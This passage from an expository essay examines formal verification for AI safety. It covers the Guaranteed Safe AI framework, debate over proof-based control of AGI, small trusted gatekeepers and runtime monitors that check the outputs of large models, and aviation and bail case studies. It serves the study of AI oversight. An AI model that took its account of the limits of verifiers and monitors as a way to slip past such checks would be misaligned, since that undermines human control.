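Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Only levels 8 and above count as strong. The top level for specifications, which would encode everything people might want in every context, is plainly out of reach. The grades for world models run from 0 to 5, and the right-hand column below adds examples from bail.

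| Level | World model | What it could mean for bail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A risk score fitted to old cases |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that imitates released defendants |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models people have proposed | A program that proposes causes of missed court dates, compared with published research |
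| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | A model of the effects of bail that criminologists have checked in full |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics | Nothing in prospect |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The points-card guarantee for first-time defendants |

Designers can verify different parts of a system to different levels. They might verify the electronics to a high level and accept a weaker model of the people who use the system.

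Even a perfect proof inherits the errors of its model, and a footnote in the paper shows how quickly they add up. Suppose a plan runs for n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If the plan is provably safe in the model, the probability that it is safe in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent and n is 1,000, this is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Over 100 steps it is about 90 per cent. To keep it at 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps.

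The 37 per cent is a lower bound, since a model can be wrong about something harmless. It holds only if ε is the chance of an error at a given step when there have been none so far. If 0.1 per cent is instead each step's overall chance of error, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the lower bound would be zero. Under either reading, ε cannot be deduced and has to be estimated by comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

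People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, instead of predicting what each person will do, and requiring the proof to hold for the whole list. This works for a lift, whose passengers may press the buttons in any order, but not for bail, because a complete list of what a released defendant might do includes committing a crime. Only a rule that released nobody could then be proved to prevent crimes by released defendants. A usable guarantee would have to limit the rate of offending, and that limit would come from court records.

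Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that easily measured substitutes tend to stop matching actual harm once a system optimises for them. They reply that most approaches to AI safety require specifying a goal somewhere, and that an explicit goal can at least be inspected.

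### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary will find that way. They want hardware that will not run any program or carry out any dangerous action without a valid proof of safety. In a talk that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, and contrasted this standard with proof in "the weak sense of persuading some judge".

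The first step of their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. The step is sound for a fully described computer with finitely many states, although the shortest proof may be far too long to find. It is much weaker for the world outside the computer. If our axioms about courts or viruses do not yield a proof of safety, the theorem guarantees only that safety fails in some situation consistent with the axioms, and that situation may never occur.

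Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about whether a transistor would fail on the way down. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

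Dickson expects biology to be far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include DNA synthesis machines that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the state of the art was simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Better AI would help to find proofs, but the bottleneck is building the models and measuring the starting conditions. One would also have to check that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no faulty part or hidden back door.

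Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, turned down an offer to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough, and that this effort would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why.

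Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature. A guarantee can also allow for some failures, such as a proof that the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. For viruses, it might be enough to block every sequence whose proteins might get the virus into a human cell, though a model this cautious would also block some useful gene therapies. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup when they differ. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro adds that a biosafety board could judge safety instead of the DNA machine. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof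 would show that the machine makes only those.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and replied under the same post that advocates stress well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, and the dangers of advanced AI when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware, asked for a demonstration, and said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The last point is unfair, because a guarantee depends on assumptions and it makes sense to check whether they still hold, as the court with the holiday closure should have done. But the complaint about shifting domains is a good one, and Ammann largely concedes it for public decisions. She writes that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out reliably. Decisions about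 bail, child protection and parole all depend on what one person will do.

The bridge example supports both sides. Theory made bridges much safer, but as Dickson observes, structural engineers use their models to produce estimates, and nobody proves that a bridge will stand.

### Which neural networks can be verified

The points card has 32 possible inputs. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its inputs can vary continuously, so nobody can try them all. A standard method is to take a range of inputs and calculate the range of outputs the network could produce from it. If that range contains no unsafe outputs, the property is proved for those inputs.

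The ranges tend to become much too wide. A discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post *Provably Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges treats the two x's as unrelated, so it gives a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). Cutting the range of x into ten pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 20 inputs, cutting each into ten pieces produces 10²⁰ combinations. More sophisticated methods track how values are related, which delays this growth but doesn't prevent it.

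By 2025 the best dedicated tools, such as α,β-CROWN, could verify image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. The property they usually verify is local robustness, which means that no change to a given image below a stated size can change the network's answer. Researchers have also proved other properties of much smaller networks, including some used for aircraft collision avoidance. Local robustness is a modest guarantee because it covers one image at a time and doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a network that classifies a tumour as healthy tissue can still be robust on that image.

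Large language models are too large to verify. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. One participant in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* expected range-tracking on a model with 405 billion parameters to produce bounds too wide to rule anything out. Ammann largely agrees about large models and says that the framework does not seek guarantees about them. Instead, the large model can propose anything, and a small trusted gatekeeper acts on the proposal only if it comes with a proof.

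Much of the practical progress has followed that route. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported on "vericoding", in which an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The success rate on a related task, automatic verification, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, so even a 27 per cent success rate is useful.

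There is much less to report on physical systems. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million over three to five years to Safeguarded AI, a programme under Dalrymple. One proposed test is a mechanical lock, which is much simpler than a courthouse because it has only a handful of moving parts, all made to order. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds bet Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the framework, $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced at least three copies of a lock with a formally verified design that cannot be picked. Experts would have until the end of 2027 to try to pick any such lock. Goldhaber later wrote under *Provably Safe AI* that his estimate of winning had fallen below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

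### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that verification is mathematically impossible. The oldest result they cite is Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

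No checker can correctly judge the safety of every program. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, orders an unlawful detention. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes. A checker that could judge the safety of every program could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

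Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the points card. It also allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. An agency buying software can accept those wrongful rejections because it can require vendors to write programs that are easy to verify, just as a building inspector can refuse a design too convoluted to assess.

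Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having a second general system supervise the first does not help, because someone must then verify the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system can be verified at a given moment, though this may require enormous computing power, and that narrow systems that have stopped changing can remain certified. This implies that a public agency should freeze the version it has verified and require a new proof with every update.

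*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once, under strict definitions of the three terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

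The proof uses a system, A, that checks whether programs always finish, and a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs that the program finishes, the program runs forever. If A outputs anything else, the program stops at once. A safe system cannot output that the program finishes, because doing so would make the claim false. A must therefore output something else, and the program finishes. Anyone who trusts that A is safe can follow this reasoning and prove that the program finishes. A person can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI by this definition.

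The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on whether a machine decides better than a person. The system it describes gives no wrong answers. It does not answer a question designed to trap it, and no bail hearing depends on a question like that. A person can answer it only by assuming that the machine is safe, and people have no comparable assurance about their own reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result may not hold under looser, practical definitions of safety and trust, although they prove a similar limit for systems whose stated probabilities only have to be roughly right.

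A newer result uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they can't be described more briefly than by listing them. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes each decision, with its input and the policy it should obey, as a string x. The theorem states that for any fixed, sound proof system, there is a threshold for n above which the system can never prove both that x complies with the policy and that x has complexity greater than n.

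The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement with n equal to one million. A short program could then search all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the x in that statement. The program might be 10,000 symbols long, plus about 20 binary digits to write the number one million. It would print a string that, according to the proof, no program shorter than a million symbols could print.

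Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns proving that a decision is both compliant and complex, and the obstacle is proving complexity, which was already known to be difficult from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work in 1974. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car must keep a gap longer than its braking distance, a checker can compare the two numbers, however complex the rest of the scene is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is good advice, but it works only because the theorem does not rule out such proofs for complex decisions.

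Other results concern computing time. Young reports that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Many everyday problems are also NP-complete. So is the problem of solving large logical puzzles, yet Tegmark and Omohundro note that programs for solving them do an excellent job on practical examples.

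### The premise about the person

Formal verification alone cannot show that a machine decides better than people. The claim is R(machine) < R(human), where R is expected loss, and a proof about the machine covers only the left-hand side. This limit is more serious than undecidability. Suppose somebody proves that a bail program's expected loss is at most 0.20. To conclude that it beats the judges of Dane County, we must also know that their expected loss is above 0.20. No set of axioms describes those judges, so somebody has to observe them and count their mistakes, which is difficult because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. If the evidence supports a loss above 0.20 for the judges with 95 per cent confidence, the conclusion deserves no more than 95 per cent confidence, however rigorous the proof about the program.

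The figure of 0.20 would depend on data, since it assumes a particular mix of cases and particular rates of offending. Most specifications do not limit the expected loss. A card that recommended release for everyone would satisfy the requirement about first-time defendants, and the proof would be even shorter, but it would release every dangerous defendant.

Verification gives machines one advantage over people. An agency can prove that a program never reads a defendant's race or never recommends detention for a first non-violent charge. It cannot prove either of these about a judge, whose past decisions can only make such claims more or less believable. When a community wants a requirement met in every case, that is a good reason to want verified software somewhere in the process. But such a proof doesn't show that the software chooses better among the decisions that meet the requirement,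 and a program that never reads race may read a postcode that acts as a proxy for it.

Benefit calculations come closest to a case where proof alone can show that a machine does at least as well as people. If a statute fixes the entitlement exactly, and a program provably computes it from the recorded facts, the program makes no calculation errors. It is therefore at least as good at calculation as any official, and nobody needs to study the officials to know it. To show that the program is better, the agency must find at least one calculation error by its staff, and to show that the improvement justifies the cost, it must count those errors. But an official who telephones a claimant about an odd-looking income figure may prevent an error that the program would carry through.

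## When the best decision in a model is not the best in the world

A statute can determine the right answer to a benefit claim, but not when a pilot should climb to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can instead model how aircraft and pilots behave, assign a numerical loss to each outcome, and compute the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. They did this for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which advises airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. ACAS X is a good test of this method because nearly everyone agrees on the aim and several research groups have searched hard for situations where the system fails.

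### From written rules to a computed table

ACAS X is the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, and other countries followed. TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are too small, it issues an advisory to climb, descend or level off. In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reports that few people understand TCAS's handwritten rules well enough to change them, and that more than 80 per cent of its alerts come when the aircraft are safely separated. Needless alerts disrupt traffic, and pilots who get too many may stop trusting the system.

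The designers of ACAS X described the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. A state is the situation at one moment, including the two aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time until they could collide. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. After an advisory to climb, for example, the aircraft will probably be one step higher a second later, but it may be two steps higher or no higher. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

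The fourth part is a set of penalties. Rosenkrans quotes weights of 1 for a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and 0.01 for an alert. An alert is therefore worth issuing only if it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The ratio of these weights is a value judgement, like ℓ in the bail example.

Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

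V(s) = minimum over actions a of [cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state.

This invented example has two decision points. At the later one, the aircraft are either at the same height or well apart. If they are at the same height, the chance of a near collision is 30 per cent without an alert and 2 per cent with one. The cost of staying silent is therefore 0.30 and the cost of an alert is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the alert is better and V is 0.03. If the aircraft are well apart, staying silent has no cost. At the earlier point, an immediate alert would leave a 0.5 per cent risk of a near collision, for a total cost of 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. The cost of waiting is 0.03 times the chance that the aircraft end up at the same height. If that chance is 20 per cent, the cost of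 waiting is 0.006, so waiting is better. If it is 80 per cent, the cost of waiting is 0.024, so the system should alert at once.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, put the real problem at up to 10 million states. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, yet the backward calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table of the penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. No rule with the same information can do better in the model, apart from the error from dividing continuous motion into steps.

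Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the best action can be to delay the alert, because a moment later it will be clearer which one will end up higher. A simplified version of the table gives no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because its model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. A late alert therefore carried a penalty and could not help. Both versions were calculated correctly, but a real pilot might react in three seconds, so the simplified one would withhold a warning that might have saved the aircraft. The full model allows for a wide range of response times.

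### Simulated gains over TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS on recorded and simulated encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) gives a second set of results, from 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried a system. Near collisions happened 0.28 per cent as often with ACAS X as with no system, and 0.8 per cent as often with TCAS. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) summarises a third set, from a 2022 European validation exercise that tested ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners.

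| Simulation | Cut in near-collision risk, compared with TCAS | Cut in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% | 40% |
| Lee and colleagues | 65% | 18% |
| European validation, pilots follow advisories | 16–24% | about 60% overall |
| European validation, one pilot does not | 47% | about 60% overall |

These studies tested different versions on different encounters, so the figures do not form a trend. But they show how much the size of the benefit depends on the simulated traffic and pilots. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X also did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 38 per cent more advisories. The designers had not modelled these approaches explicitly, because such approaches carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake.

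### Checking the table against a proof

Simulations can miss rare failures, so the Federal Aviation Administration, which was developing ACAS X, also sponsored a formal analysis. The table was too big to verify directly, so *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) first proves which advisories are safe in which situations, then examines the table's advisories. Its model is a hybrid system, which combines sudden events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion.

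One advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. A pilot who obeys it as weakly as the model allows will curve upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then climb in a straight line. Each point on this path is the centre of a disc that has a radius of 500 feet and extends 100 feet above and below the point. If the other aircraft is always below or to the side of these discs, there can be no near collision, because a pilot who obeys more vigorously will only be higher. The safe region for that advisory consists of all the starting positions and speeds for which this is true. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to prove that this reasoning holds for every path the model permits. They also turned each region into a formula, so checking one entry in the table takes only simple arithmetic.

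The check covered 648.6 billion grid points, and 97.7 per cent of them passed on the assumption that pilots respond after three seconds. That figure includes both points where the table's advisory was provably safe and points where no advisory was provably safe. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the test although another would have passed. This does not mean a 2.3 per cent chance of disaster, because the grid has more points where the danger is greater and some of the failures were false alarms caused by cautious assumptions.

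Others were real faults. In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they will swap heights and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off in the path of the descending aircraft, which passes within 67 feet vertically about 20 seconds later. The main cause was that the table's estimate of how long the aircraft would take to meet was wrong, and the designers began correcting it.

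The analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted advisories that a later one could correct. The number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed pilots would react.

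Even a table with no failures would be safe only under the model's assumptions. The system must know both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, and neither aircraft may turn. The pilot must follow the advisory within a set time and with at least a minimum acceleration, while the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The comparison also did not cover the spaces between grid points, where ACAS X blends the costs at neighbouring points. An advisory that is not the best at any corner of a grid cell can therefore be the best in the middle. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

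The assumption about the other aircraft is the hardest to accept, since its pilot will also be trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between two players who choose independently. The other aircraft may change its vertical speed and, in one model, its direction, within fixed limits. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the other aircraft does within those limits. The proof needs the limits because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft that flies at them. The theorem shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the table will recommend it.

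Lee and colleagues used a program that ran a prototype of ACAS X in a simulator and searched for the most likely sequence of events that would end in a near collision. It found such a sequence in 18 per cent of the two-aircraft encounters it searched and 25 per cent of those with three aircraft. In one two-aircraft encounter, the aircraft swapped heights during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot who had been told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same climb rate, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. Because the program deliberately searched for unlucky events, the percentages reveal little about ordinary flights, but the failures it found gave the designers specific problems to work on.

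Regulators approved ACAS Xa without a complete proof. The European Union (2025) now lets large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS.

### Überlingen and the duty to obey

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, which advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the descending aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes a similar conflict over Japan the year before. Last-moment manoeuvres by both crews saved the 677 people on board, though 100 were injured.

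The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, responded to Überlingen by making it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

But a flaw in TCAS had also contributed to the collision. The version on board could reverse an advisory that was not working, but it failed to do so when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other's height. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that an advisory telling the Boeing to climb instead would have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL counts eight more cases of this flaw in European airspace over the next five years. The standard for a corrected version came out in 2008, but Europe did not make that version compulsory until December 2015, so for years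 pilots were required to follow a system with a known defect.

The duty to obey TCAS was still reasonable. When two aircraft carry TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both crews obey, the aircraft move apart. If one crew obeys TCAS and the other obeys a controller who cannot see the advisories, the aircraft may well move the same way. Leaving each crew to choose could therefore be worse than having both follow either source alone. This argument requires only good reason to think that obeying TCAS leads to fewer collisions than the alternatives, not proof that TCAS is always right. It also depends on how TCAS coordinates aircraft. Overruling a bail risk score for one defendant does not make the score wrong for the next, so the argument gives no general reason to put machines above people.

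### Where the gap comes from

Transition probabilities can be wrong, especially when they describe people. Stroeve reports that in American data from 2008 to 2016, excluding parallel approaches, pilots followed only 62 per cent of advisories to climb or descend. In European data, pilots ignored or did the opposite of about 10 per cent of first advisories of all types. In Stroeve's simulations, risk depended far more on whether pilots responded than on whether the aircraft used TCAS or ACAS Xa.

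The costs in a model can also be wrong. Early in the project, the designers of ACAS X penalised only near collisions and a few types of alert. The resulting table behaved in ways they found unacceptable, so they added many more costs, recalculated the table, checked its behaviour and adjusted the costs again. The final table is optimal for the final costs, but the designers chose those costs partly because they liked how the table behaved.

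A model may also leave out something that matters. A crew lining up for a parallel runway intends to stay on its own side, but the system has no information about intentions. A bail model has the same problem if it omits whether a defendant has a lift to court. Conditions can also change. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would have made TCAS alert too often to be useful.

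Finally, people react to the rule itself. An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell a pilot to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite, and one study found 15 such cases in French airspace over two years. The corrected version announces "Level off, level off". Pilots also act on what they see. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, 45 per cent of the reasons given for not following an advisory were that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye.

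It is possible to say how much a wrong model can cost. Let M(d) be the expected loss of decision rule d in the model, and R(d) its expected loss in the world. Suppose the two never differ by more than δ for any rule. If m is the best rule in the model and w the best in the world, then

R(m) ≤ M(m) + δ ≤ M(w) + δ ≤ R(w) + 2δ

The first and last steps use the limit on the model's error, and the middle step holds because m has the lowest loss in the model. The model's best rule is therefore at most 2δ worse in the world than the best rule there is. Suppose we know from records that judges have an expected loss of 0.27, and that δ is 0.02. A machine with a loss of 0.24 in the model has a loss of at most 0.26 in the world, so it does better than the judges. A machine with a loss of 0.26 in the model might have a loss of 0.28 in the world, which is worse than the judges' loss. Like ε in the earlier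 bound for plans of many steps, δ has to come from observation.

### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the best rule makes the model's errors matter more. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. For example, an analyst might compare ten rules that all have the same true value, μ. The analyst estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the rule with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the winning estimate is μ plus the largest of the ten errors, so on average it is too high.

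The largest error is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x. On average, then, the winner looks 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. With two rules the figure is 0.56, with 100 it is 2.51 and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

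The highest estimate can be too high on average even when some rules are better than others. If each estimate is unbiased, the highest one is, on average, at least as large as the true value of the best rule, and the chosen rule can't be better than the best rule. So on average, the chosen rule's estimate is either too high or exactly right. The bias from picking the highest estimate is small when one rule is far ahead, and an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't add to it.

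Reporting only the best of many scores can distort a comparison between machines and people. A developer may test 1,000 versions of a program in a simulator and report the highest score, while the judges or pilots get one score for what they already do. Picking the highest score favors versions that were lucky in the simulator, which gives the program an advantage the people don't have.

Something close to this may have happened with ACAS X. Analysts usually simulate an encounter with perfect altimeters and allow for altimeter error afterwards. Stroeve included the errors in the simulation, where a small error could change the series of advisories and lead to a very different outcome. The usual method often underestimated the risk of a near collision, and the underestimate was larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. One explanation Stroeve offers is that the designers had tuned ACAS Xa using these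 low estimates, and so had favoured tables whose risk the estimates understated. Nobody had optimised the older TCAS rules in such detail. Stroeve tested a development version on a limited set of encounters and does not conclude that TCAS is safer.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen rule again, using data or a simulator that was not used to choose it. The new estimate is not inflated by any luck that helped the rule get chosen. But the analyst must hold back data that could have improved the rule, and a second simulator built on the same mistaken assumptions will produce the same errors.

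Shrinkage corrects the estimates before the choice. It pulls each one towards the average for rules of that kind, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. If the true values have mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the corrected value is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

If m is 0 and τ² is 1, a complex rule's estimate of 2, with an error variance of 3, shrinks to 0.5. A simple rule's estimate of 1, with an error variance of 0.25, shrinks to 0.8, so the simple rule now ranks above the complex one. The analyst has to know roughly how much rules of this kind vary, and will sometimes pass over a rule that really was exceptional.

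Robust optimisation chooses the rule with the best worst-case result across several plausible models. Suppose a finely tuned table would allow 2 near collisions per million encounters if pilots respond promptly and 12 if they are slow, while a cruder table would allow 4 and 6. The robust choice is the cruder table, because its worst case is 6 rather than 12. But if pilots turn out to be prompt, it allows twice as many near collisions as the tuned table would. On average, the tuned table is better if the chance of slow pilots is below 25 per cent. Guarding against every possibility has even greater drawbacks. Michael Castle, an engineer on the ACAS X project whom Rosenkrans quotes, pointed out that a system could in theory keep all aircraft apart by alerting pilots all the time.

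A runtime monitor leaves the optimised rule in place and checks each decision it makes. Jeannin and colleagues suggested comparing every advisory with the proved safe regions before the pilot hears it, and substituting a safe one where necessary. The monitor would be another component to certify. Because the regions are cautious, it would also overrule some safe advisories, and it cannot help when no advisory is safe or when the other aircraft turns. A court could not check each decision this way, because nobody has proved a safe region for releasing defendants. It could check only whether the share of released defendants who miss their court dates stays close to the model's forecast, and it would already have decided many cases with a faulty model by the time a gap became visible.

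## Comparisons drawn from past decisions

The probabilities in a model of bail and any estimate of how often judges are wrong have to come from court records. Courts and hospitals hold millions of past cases, and it is easy to compute what a machine would have decided in each. It is harder to score the machine's decision when it differs from the official's.

### The outcomes nobody recorded

Bail records, like Burgess's parole files, show only how released people behaved. If a program would have released a man whom the judge detained, nobody can know whether he would have returned for trial. This is called the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper on bail by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, and says the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. A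 bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The obvious way to estimate how detained people would have behaved is to assume they would have acted like released people with the same recorded facts, but this can be wrong if the judge relied on something that wasn't recorded. For example, a judge might release 70 of 100 men with identical files, and 7 of the 70 miss court. Under this assumption, 3 of the other 30 would have missed court too, so a program that released all 100 would have produced 10 missed dates. But the judge may have detained those 30 because of something that came up in the hearing. If half of them would have missed court, the program would have produced 22 missed dates.

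*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when judges know things the records leave out, the data can show only a range for the machine's performance. Two assumptions would narrow that range to a single figure. The first is that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The second is that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

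### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, recovered some of the missing outcomes. New York City assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random, since the judge on shift hears whoever the police bring in. Lenient and strict judges therefore see the same mix of people on average, and the lenient judges' records show what happened when they released the sort of defendant a strict judge would have detained.

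For example, suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 60, of whom 9 miss court. A program then reviews the files of the 90 people the lenient judges released and selects the 30 it rates as riskiest to be detained. We know whether each of the 90 missed court, so we can count the program's results without guessing any outcomes. If 12 of the 30 it selected missed court, then 6 of the remaining 60 did, compared with 9 of the 60 released by the strict judges. The program has done better at the same release rate.

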